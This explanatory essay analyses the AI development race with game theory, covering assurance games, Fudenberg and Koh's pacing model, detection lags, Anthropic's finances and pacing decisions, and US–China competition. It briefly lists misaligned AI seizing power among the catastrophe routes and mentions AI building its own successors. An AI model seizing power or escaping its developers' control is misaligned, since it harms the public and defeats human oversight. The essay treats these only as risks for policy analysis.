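Under the experiment's rules, changing the level of danger can change the game. If players could only choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, their best choices would depend on the chance of a setback after always choosing Unsafe.

| Chance of a setback | Best choice against a Safe rival | Best choice against an Unsafe rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
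| Below 13% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| 13% to 51% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 51% to 92% | Safe | Unsafe | Assurance game |
| Above 92% | Safe | Safe | No dilemma |

People who disagree about which game AI developers are playing may therefore just disagree about how dangerous AI is. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this argument about superintelligence. It responds to a writer who thought a treaty could work only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

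In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, that side either gains W or loses control of it, which costs everyone D. Let q be the chance of losing control. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, compared with 0 if neither side builds. A side that expects its rival to hold back prefers to do the same if

qD > (1 − q)W, so q > W/(W + D).

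The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to pause if the others do, once q, the probability that racing ends in doom, is high enough. The threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad. Several heads of AI companies have put the danger at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates a mutual pause could be stable.

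The essay is right that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. But how much each side needs to trust its rival does depend on this, as it did with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. With W at 1, D at 9 and q at 20 percent, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so, assuming losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 percent.

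The size of W relative to D is also disputable. A commenter on the essay noted that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. That would make W very large and raise the crossover.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds an assurance game among companies too, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits.

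### Does the winner really win?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum based their assurance game partly on doubts about how much the winner of a race would gain. They think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in at least five ways. Misaligned AI might seize power, or someone might misuse AI that does what it's told. A state might start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. A series of disruptions could bring down important institutions, or people could gradually hand control to machines because their competitors were doing so. Getting AI to do what its developers intend would directly prevent only the first of these, so the winner of the race would still face the others.

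Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI development would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced AI both to study and to help with their work. This argument has some merit, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Legislators and diplomats, whose work AI can't speed up nearly as much, also have less time.

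It is also unclear whether a lead would bring lasting power. An AI that could overwhelm today's armies might be of little use against a country whose own AI was only slightly worse. A trailing state could also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model, since companies' security is not yet good enough to stop a determined government from taking it. Some people expect the leader to pull far ahead once AI starts improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

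Their argument is less help to a state that is sure its rival will race, because their own payoffs then favour racing. They take no position on whether such a state should race, since they think extinction might be far worse than domination by a rival, and the payoffs don't fully reflect this. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. The clearest pattern in the experiment fits this, since players chose Unsafe more often after their rivals had.

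In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought states were not yet racing to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers were publishing their models for anyone to download. This leaves open whether companies were racing one another.

Companies could also race towards an outcome that none of them wants. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The model also suggests that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. So developers might not stop even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum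 convinced all of them that the race was a mistake.

### What would make developers more careful?

Drug companies, like AI developers, profit from being first. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive.

The market and legal pressures that make companies invest in safety are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product and so can't take their business elsewhere. A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. If a firm worth $100 billion risks causing $1 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose at most a tenth of that amount.

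In the earlier payoff tables, Askell and colleagues' conditions for cooperation lowered the trust a developer needed. Some of these conditions can also make a developer more careful in a race already under way. Enmity falls if rivals share the gains from AI or the runner-up still does well. A team with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, but it can take every precaution when enmity is 0.2.

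Askell and colleagues give an example from OpenAI, where all three worked. In 2018 the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before it did. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts corners because it expects the runner-up to try to overtake it, so a promise like this reduces the danger only if the leader believes it.

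Trust between companies can grow or shrink quickly, because a company has reason to trust its rival less when it sees the rival trusting it less. Racing also becomes more likely when a less cautious company underestimates the danger. That company sees little risk in pushing ahead, and a more cautious rival that expects this has more reason to race. Correcting the mistake could help both companies without changing the technology.

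Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is much of an advantage. Later entrants to a market can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and some economists think this often outweighs the benefits of going first. AI development may also have no finish line. If companies are only trying to stay ahead from one year to the next, a runner-up can hope to catch up later, though it still has a reason to hurry when the gap is small.

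How safely developers act also depends on how badly a disaster would hurt the one that caused it. Armstrong and colleagues give disaster a value of 0. If it were −1, with everything else unchanged, the leader in the two-team example could maintain a safety level of 0.8 rather than 0.4, because the runner-up would be more afraid to overtake by reducing its own safety. The value may be closer to 0 for a firm that can lose only what it owns, though its leaders may personally fear something far worse.

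In the original model, two equally capable teams would keep their safety level at 0 even if the disaster were much worse, because each could still win for certain by being slightly less careful than the other. But if luck can decide a close race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues assume, a worse disaster or a better outcome for second place would make both teams more careful.

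## When can rivals hold each other to a slower pace?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once how careful to be and cannot respond to what its rivals do. But AI companies can change speed at any time and watch one another closely, so a company tempted to abandon a slower pace has to consider how its rivals will respond.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, his counterpart at Anthropic, agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quoted both men in *Racing to Ruin*. Two months later, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists worked out when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace with nobody forcing them.

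### A safety threshold that moves

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed). Its capability is the total progress it has made so far. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the most capable AI that researchers and institutions know how to handle. If g is 0.5, safety work moves half as fast as a racing firm.

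Neither firm is in danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may rise as the leader gets further above the threshold, but a follower adds nothing to it. Pacing in the model means that two firms that start on the threshold both move at speed g, which lets them avoid all risk.

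A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a rate β:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2 and β is 1, so a firm 0.1 ahead earns 35 percent more than its rival.

The firms also discount future profits, at a rate of 3 in the example, so a firm whose profits never changed would be worth 1/3, or about 0.333, per unit of initial profit. If both firms pace and g is 0.5, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but a hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. With a constant hazard of 0.9, each firm is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345.

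In the published example, the hazard grows as the leader moves away from safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this growing hazard with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value. They chose the growth so that the effective hazard is 0.9. Using a constant hazard of 0.9 instead gives the same values for racing and pacing and simplifies the arithmetic.

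The numbers are illustrative. If the discount rate were 3 per year, a dollar due in a year would be worth five cents today, so the example's unit of time must be much longer than a year.

### Three ranges of danger

What the firms do depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
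| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing by everyone |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer the joint race, as in Deadlock. Neither can hold the other to a slower pace, because a firm that always races earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does.

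The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by slowing alone while its rival races. If the hazard exceeds this cutoff, a leader on the threshold does better by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows.

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing together (0.40) to racing together (0.345), but each will race if it expects the other to. This is the assurance game again, with payoffs derived from profits and risk rather than assumed, as they were in the earlier tables. The range between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. If β were zero, firms that preferred a slower pace would adopt it.

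Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. With the hazard fixed at 0.9, only racing can last if g is below 0.1, and racing by everyone can't last if g is above 0.55. But these results depend on the hazard jumping as soon as the leader crosses the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh found that if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, a race can remain stable even when safety work is almost as fast as racing.

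### Why the leader doesn't slow first

Suppose the leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. The leader slows to the safe pace of 0.5 while the follower races at 1, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Over that period, the leader's progress raises its profit as fast as the follower's progress lowers it, so the leader's profit stays flat. The period is worth 0.150 to the leader.

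Discounting reduces later payoffs to 55 percent of what they would be worth today. If the follower joins in pacing once it has caught up, later payoffs add 0.55 × 0.40, or about 0.220, for a total of 0.370. If the follower keeps racing and the leader resumes racing too, they add about 0.189, for a total of 0.3396. Racing from the start would have been worth 0.3448.

Whether slowing down is a mistake for the leader depends only on how the follower responds. If the follower always races, the leader gets a short period of safety, which isn't worth losing its lead. Fudenberg and Koh's leader therefore never slows down, even though it would be better off if both firms slowed down.

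But the leader loses only 0.0052 by slowing if the follower doesn't respond, and gains 0.0251 if the follower does. By the earlier formula, L/(L + G), the leader should try slowing if it thinks the follower is at least 17 percent likely to respond. It can take that chance because it will see immediately whether the follower slows, and can start racing again if not.

But once the leader is more than about 0.29 ahead, which gives it some 2.4 times the follower's profit, slowing immediately is worth less to it than racing forever, even if the follower is certain to join the slowdown. The follower never slows while it is behind, because its progress adds no risk until it reaches the leader. In this model, a leader that wants a slower pace has to let its rival catch up first, which is a large concession for a company that is far in front.

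### How the threat of a race sustains restraint

Suppose the two firms start level on the threshold and must each choose, once and for all, whether to pace or race. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas give these values:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 0.400, B gets 0.400 | A gets 0.256, B gets 0.417 |
| **A races** | A gets 0.417, B gets 0.256 | A gets 0.345, B gets 0.345 |

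This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms race.

Now suppose each firm watches the other and follows what game theorists call a grim trigger. Each paces for as long as the other does, and if either breaks away, both race forever. A firm that breaks away no longer gets 0.417, because its rival immediately starts racing too. It gets 0.345 from the joint race, which is less than the 0.400 it gets by continuing to pace. The threat turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any treaty, fine or inspector.

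A threat works only if the other side believes it. Here the threat to race is believable because racing is each firm's best reply to a racing rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms value joint pacing at least as much as joint racing. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on arms races, notes that models without a time dimension can't show whether such threats would work.

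Under a grim trigger, a firm that misreads a rival's routine release as a breakout starts a race that never ends. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a milder arrangement, in which mistakes do less damage because firms respond only to each other's current positions. A firm that has moved slightly ahead of safety stops, the other catches up, and they keep to the slower pace together once safety reaches them.

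But the milder arrangement works only if the firms are still close to the threshold. Models that are already too capable stay dangerous during a pause, and profits stop growing while the firms wait for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms prefer to race forever once they are more than about 0.06 above the threshold, and they get that far in only 0.12 units of time. After that point, an alarm could convince both firms of the danger, and they could still keep racing.

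*Racing to Ruin* describes a similar "nothing left to lose" effect. If AI that firms have already built carries a permanent risk, stopping doesn't remove that risk, so a firm's only reason to stop is to avoid adding to it. That reason weakens as the existing risk grows, because the firm has less of a future to protect. Suppose one more step would raise a firm's profits by 50 percent and the yearly hazard by 0.2, and the discount rate is 0.1. By the paper's rule, the firm stops if 0.2 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the present hazard is at least 0.5. If the present hazard is 0.1, the ratio is 1 and the firm stops, but if the present hazard is 0.9, the ratio is only 0.2 and the firm carries on.

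The players in the race experiment responded to their rivals in roughly this way, and the researchers could reproduce their behaviour with a small set of conditional strategies. But fear of retaliation didn't make them play safe most of the time. They couldn't agree on a pace beforehand, and their race could end at any moment, which weakens the threat of later retaliation.

### When progress is hidden

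A firm can retaliate only if it notices that its rival has sped up, but AI companies develop and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore extended the model so that a rival sees new capabilities only at release, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can race unseen for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the cheating firm has a lead that it never loses.

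With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a longer lag, a firm that cheats gains more from its hidden head start than it loses in the race that follows. The lead it would build after 0.61 units would earn it two and a half times its rival's profit. At a hazard of 0.7 the limit falls to about 0.20, and at 0.5 pacing fails however short the lag. At 1 or above, pacing survives any lag, because a firm that expects its rival to pace would do so without a threat.

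Shorter lags still do harm, because they raise the trust a firm needs before it will pace. Suppose each firm either races from the start or paces until it sees that the other has raced. The table shows what each firm is worth at a hazard of 0.9, where each is worth 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race.

| Lag | Value of cheating a firm that paces | Value of pacing and being cheated | Chance of pacing that a firm must see in its rival |
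|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.345 | Any chance at all |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.284 | 77% |
| 0.6 | Just under 0.400 | 0.265 | Over 99% |

If a firm can instantly detect that its rival is racing, it can offer restraint and withdraw the offer without falling behind. As detection takes longer, a firm that offers restraint risks falling permanently behind, and cheating becomes almost as profitable as cooperating. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, for example to an outside evaluator working at the company.

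In this version of the model, an unreleased AI earns nothing and endangers nobody. If an AI can cause a disaster while still inside the company, the lag also matters because a firm that honestly kept to the slower pace could be exposed to a danger it couldn't detect. A firm that cheated would face the same danger sooner, which gives it a reason to hesitate, though perhaps not a strong one.

The two economists' earlier paper, in which stopping is permanent, also finds that slow news can prolong a race. In one of its examples, if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. With instant news, both would have stopped immediately. Even when news is fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm prefers the other to stop first, which the later version of *Racing to Ruin* compares to a war of attrition.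 The race can then go further than it ever could with instant news, on average by an amount similar in size to the delay in the news.

### When does it help to know more about a rival?

Armstrong and colleagues' seemingly contrary finding, that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, comes from a model in which a team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes one final choice. A leader that discovers a close rival can only cut corners, because it has no chance to offer restraint and see whether the rival accepts. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, learn how their rivals are behaving in time to respond. Armstrong and colleagues also note in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

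The two models also make opposite predictions about close races. Armstrong's equally matched teams take no precautions at all, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's equally matched firms are best placed to slow down, because neither has a lead to give up. Which prediction fits AI depends on whether the race has an end. The threat of a future race can deter companies somewhat if they expect to compete for years, but not if the first to reach some level of ability wins everything, because nobody will be left to retaliate.

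Publishing capabilities could therefore speed up a race in which nobody is holding back, but protect restraint once it has begun. South Africa's nuclear weapons programme can be read as evidence for both effects. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the country pursued a bomb in secret from 1971, completed its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, shortly before dismantling them. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were and didn't start programmes of their own, so secrecy may have prevented a race. But secrecy also let South Africa abandon restraint for years without facing the full response that might have deterred it.

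Faster detection can do harm even when both firms want to stop. *Racing to Ruin* includes a version in which each firm fears that its rival may never stop. Firms that are willing to stop can avoid disaster in two ways: both can stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice and follow.

In the paper's example, each firm gets 10 if both stop together and about 1.2 if they race forever. A firm that stops alone against a rival that never stops gets about 0.7. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is the sensible kind.

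| Average time before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Sensible firms can stop together, though they may also race forever |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 | Everyone races and disaster is certain |
| Less than about 0.6 | Stopping first pays, so an endless race becomes less likely |

When news that a rival has stopped travels slowly, waiting for proof means racing dangerously for a long time, so a firm may as well stop at the agreed moment. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive enough to solve the problem only when news is very fast. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, at least where trust is this low. With more trust, the outcome in the middle row of the table, where neither firm stops, no longer occurs.

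### Frustrated laggards and safer technology

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied how the gap between rivals affects a race between two states. In each period, a state can deploy a technology, wait to understand it better, or deploy a weaker version that it understands well. The weaker version is safer but less likely to win. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it with no risk.

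In this model, a laggard holds back if it is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. But a capable, very hostile laggard deploys early, because cutting corners gives it a decent chance of winning before the leader masters the technology. If the laggard catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely, and the total risk falls. Fudenberg and Koh also conclude that near-equals may find restraint easier, but for a different reason.

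Stafford and his colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the chance of a disaster. In one of their examples, where hostility is fairly low and one state is ahead, both states deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk. Above that level the trailing state can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. A safety improvement that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could leave the world in more danger, because states would take the risk more often.

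In Fudenberg and Koh's model, some kinds of safety work make restraint easier, while others make racing more attractive. Restraint becomes easier if researchers increase g, the rate at which the safe level of AI rises. If they only make it less deadly to exceed that level, the hazard falls and racing becomes more attractive. In the main example, lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 would remove any chance of lasting restraint, so two firms that could have paced themselves without risk would race and take on some risk.

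*Safety Not Guaranteed* considers only strategies that depend on each state's present knowledge, so states in its model can't punish one another for past behaviour. It still finds a middle range in which each state holds back from the riskiest deployments only if it expects the other to do the same. Three models with different rules therefore contain the same assurance game, which is some reason to think the game doesn't depend on the equations of any one model.

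### How much depends on the assumptions?

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms. More firms would probably make restraint harder, since each would have more rivals to watch and any one of them could start the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find more danger with more firms, but they are more hopeful about promises. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that convincingly commits to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that is determined to race does not slow down in response to the leader. Their earlier argument for stopping does extend to any number of firms if stops are permanent and everyone can see them immediately.

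The firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Barrett's work on climate suggests that this matters a great deal, because when the threshold is unknown, a country that overshoots slightly adds only a little to everyone's risk. Retaliation partly solves this problem. If exceeding an agreed limit by any amount starts a race, even a small overshoot brings a large loss, whether or not the real threshold is nearby. But the firms must then agree on a limit and on how to measure it, and a firm that wanted to go faster could always argue that safety had advanced further than its rivals thought.

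Pauses are reversible in the September model, as they are in real life, where a company can restart a training run whenever it likes. This makes retaliation possible, but it also gives rivals less reason to be reassured by a pause. In the first part of *Racing to Ruin*, where stops were permanent and immediately visible, a firm could safely stop at a certain point because it knew its rival would see this and prefer to stop too. A pause that is hard to reverse might therefore persuade rivals better than one that is easy to end.

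The firms in the model care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end for both. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the danger a firm imposes on others as a separate part of the incentive to race, alongside impatience and the contest with rivals. But a disaster could also hurt many people and leave the companies in business, or ruin only the company that caused it. The model's firms would fear such disasters less and be more willing to race.

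Firms can also cooperate in ways that endanger the public. Fudenberg and Koh found that in the middle range, if the firms are patient enough, both do better by taking turns making risky advances than by pacing. Shareholders would prefer this arrangement, but it would expose everyone else to a danger that pacing avoids.

Finally, safety work in the model advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, as supporters of racing argue, slowing down would also lower g. The cutoffs would rise, and restraint would last only if the hazard were greater.

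### When the firms disagree about the danger

Both firms in the model know the hazard. Without a fire alarm, real companies have to estimate it, and their estimates can differ widely.

One firm's optimism about the hazard can be enough to end restraint for both. Suppose firm A puts the hazard at 0.9 and firm B puts it at 0.4. By B's estimate, a joint race is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.4), or 0.417, which is more than the 0.400 it would get from pacing. A therefore can't restrain B by threatening to race. A knows B will race, so it races too, although by A's estimate this leaves both firms with 0.345 instead of 0.400.

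Greater fear on A's side doesn't help much. If A puts the hazard at 1.2, above the upper cutoff, it will slow down, but only while it is in the lead. Once B catches up and keeps going, A's restraint no longer keeps the most capable AI within the safe limit, so A has nothing to gain by holding back and races too. With a lead of 0.1, A's caution would delay the danger by only 0.2 units of time.

Suppose both firms put the hazard at 0.9, but each believes the other puts it at 0.4. Each expects the other to race, so both race. This is pluralistic ignorance, and an alarm could end it without changing either firm's estimate. If B really does put the hazard at 0.4, it is harder for an alarm to work, because it has to raise B's estimate above 0.5 and A has to know that it has.

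The firms could tell each other what they think, but a statement of worry is weak evidence. An optimistic firm gains if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to sound worried. With a lag of 0.3, B would get 0.464 if A kept to the slower pace while B secretly raced, compared with 0.417 from an open race. B's actions are better evidence, but A can learn from them only as quickly as it can observe what happens inside B.

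*Racing to Ruin* includes a type of rival that never stops, which Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy". A rational rival that has read the evidence differently and sincerely thinks the danger is small looks the same from the outside, so it poses the same problem for a firm deciding whether to stop. When trust is low enough in that model, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are the kind that would gladly have stopped.

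## What do firms and states gain by not slowing first?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses profit whenever its rival gets ahead. Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 when it applied to list its shares, give a rough idea of how much a real developer could lose.

### A business that could shrink as fast as it grew

Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.

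About 83 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who pay for what they use and can send their next request to another company's model. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Falling behind seems to slow revenue growth within months. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew by only 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'.

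Anthropic has also committed to spending more than $530 billion on computing over the next eight to ten years, according to Huxiu. Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure comes to between $53 billion and $66 billion a year if the payments are equal. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, so computing could absorb nearly all its revenue if that revenue stopped growing. These commitments work much like debt, because the company took them on expecting growth and must pay even if the growth doesn't come.

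A slower pace would not quickly bankrupt Anthropic, though. It had about $131 billion in cash, enough to cover roughly two years of those payments without any revenue. It expected to raise another $56 billion to $63 billion from its November share sale, based on the price range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It could also keep selling its existing models during a slowdown. The more immediate danger is that customers would leave for a better model and not come back.

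Shareholders often press a listed company to put profit first, but Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to do so. The company has a legal duty to balance their interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Anthropic's leaders could therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but they would still have to pay for computers and keep their staff. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries.

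Other developers are under similar pressure. Elon Musk's SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and Parekh expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. OpenAI said it was holding off on a listing in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

AI-assisted research makes a small lead more valuable. Suppose one company is six weeks ahead of another, and each company's research doubles in speed when its models reach a certain level. The leader works at double speed for six weeks before its rival reaches that level. The rival is still six weeks behind, but the gap in ability is now twice as large. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", or have AI build its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies list even remote risks in such filings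 to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this isn't quite a forecast. But if Anthropic's managers believe it, slowing this research while rivals continued would look to them like giving up the business.

### Promises and their price

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a firm commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the new policy requires a pause only if Anthropic leads the field and there is a material risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that the old promise was untenable because a pause by Anthropic alone would let less careful companies take the lead.

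Kaplan's reasoning fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm that is behind adds no risk by advancing, so holding back makes no one safer. But companies a few months apart can easily disagree about who is leading, and each could say that another has the duty to pause. Anthropic's old promise may also have reassured rivals, who now have less reason to expect the company to slow. Memorandum points out that every participant in every arms race has used the same logic as Kaplan.

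That same month, Anthropic finished training a model of its powerful Mythos class, but it didn't release the model to the public until June. While Anthropic finished its safeguards, a few partners used the model to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). The outlet thinks the wait probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also turned away Chinese-controlled companies.

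The delay can't have been ruinous, since Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, while the public still had no access to the model. Revenue might have grown faster with an earlier release, but a company with other good products can evidently hold back its best one for a few months and prosper.

Delaying a model's training may set a company back more than delaying its release, because the company can't use the model for its own research in the meantime. In November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. Anthropic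 also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, the effort to make AI behave as its developers intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

### The race to the top

Amodei's case for building AI at all depends on the claim that a careful company can lead its competitors to be more careful too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this "race to the top" is supposed to work. When new employees have chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

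The race to the top reduces what a company loses by acting carefully alone, since the good staff and customers it attracts partly make up for the lost time. That could work well for safety practices that take fairly little time or money and are easy to see, such as publishing an assessment of a model's risks. It is less likely to work for slowing down, because a slower company gives its competitors a chance to win the customers and engineers who care most about having the best model.

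Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over others, but its lead also makes everyone go faster. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but that claim is difficult to check because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the company.

In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that looked to him more like an attempt to win the race. ifeng mentions the computing deals, a secret team designing chips, the weaker safety promises and Claude taking over 26 percent of the company's research and development tasks. Calvin thought Anthropic's employees would have condemned OpenAI for the same things. Amodei answered with nine decisions that had lost Anthropic money or time, including the four-month wait with Mythos. Both lists can be accurate, because a company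 in an assurance game would make sacrifices it could bear and keep racing where it thought its rivals would not slow down.

### Why a state fears slowing first

States race for economic reasons, but also because they fear for their security. Scholars of international relations describe a "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. The rival then arms itself too, and both may end up in more danger, even if neither wanted to attack. AI is especially prone to this because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help repair or exploit them. A government that learns of a rival's new model can't tell which use the rival has in mind.

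In the United States, people often cite China to argue against any domestic rule that would slow AI companies. If American developers slow and Chinese ones don't, they say, China will take the lead. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, while seeking China's cooperation on safety.

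In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Chinese officials may be hard to persuade, since they could read this as an invitation to accept second place permanently. Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works best for rivals of roughly equal strength, and a weaker side would have little reason to stop catching up.

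How much the United States could slow without losing its lead depends partly on how far behind China is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used benchmark scores to estimate that China's best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in December 2026. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Comparisons of released models can also understate the American lead when an American company has withheld a stronger model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

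The argument that a long American slowdown would be reckless if the lead over China is only three months assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a slower American frontier would slow China too. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and can steal American models and methods. They would have less to copy if American models were less capable.

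Suppose the United States is three months ahead and works at half speed for six months, and so makes three months' worth of progress.

| Share of China's progress that depends on the American frontier | China's progress in six months | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months' worth | None |
| Half | 4.5 months' worth | 1.5 months |
| All | 3 months' worth | 3 months |

The true share is probably somewhere in between, since Chinese developers also do original research. Copying therefore weakens the China argument but does not refute it. It also gives the United States a reason to protect its models better, although better protection would mean that an American slowdown slows China less.

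### What the United States and China agreed

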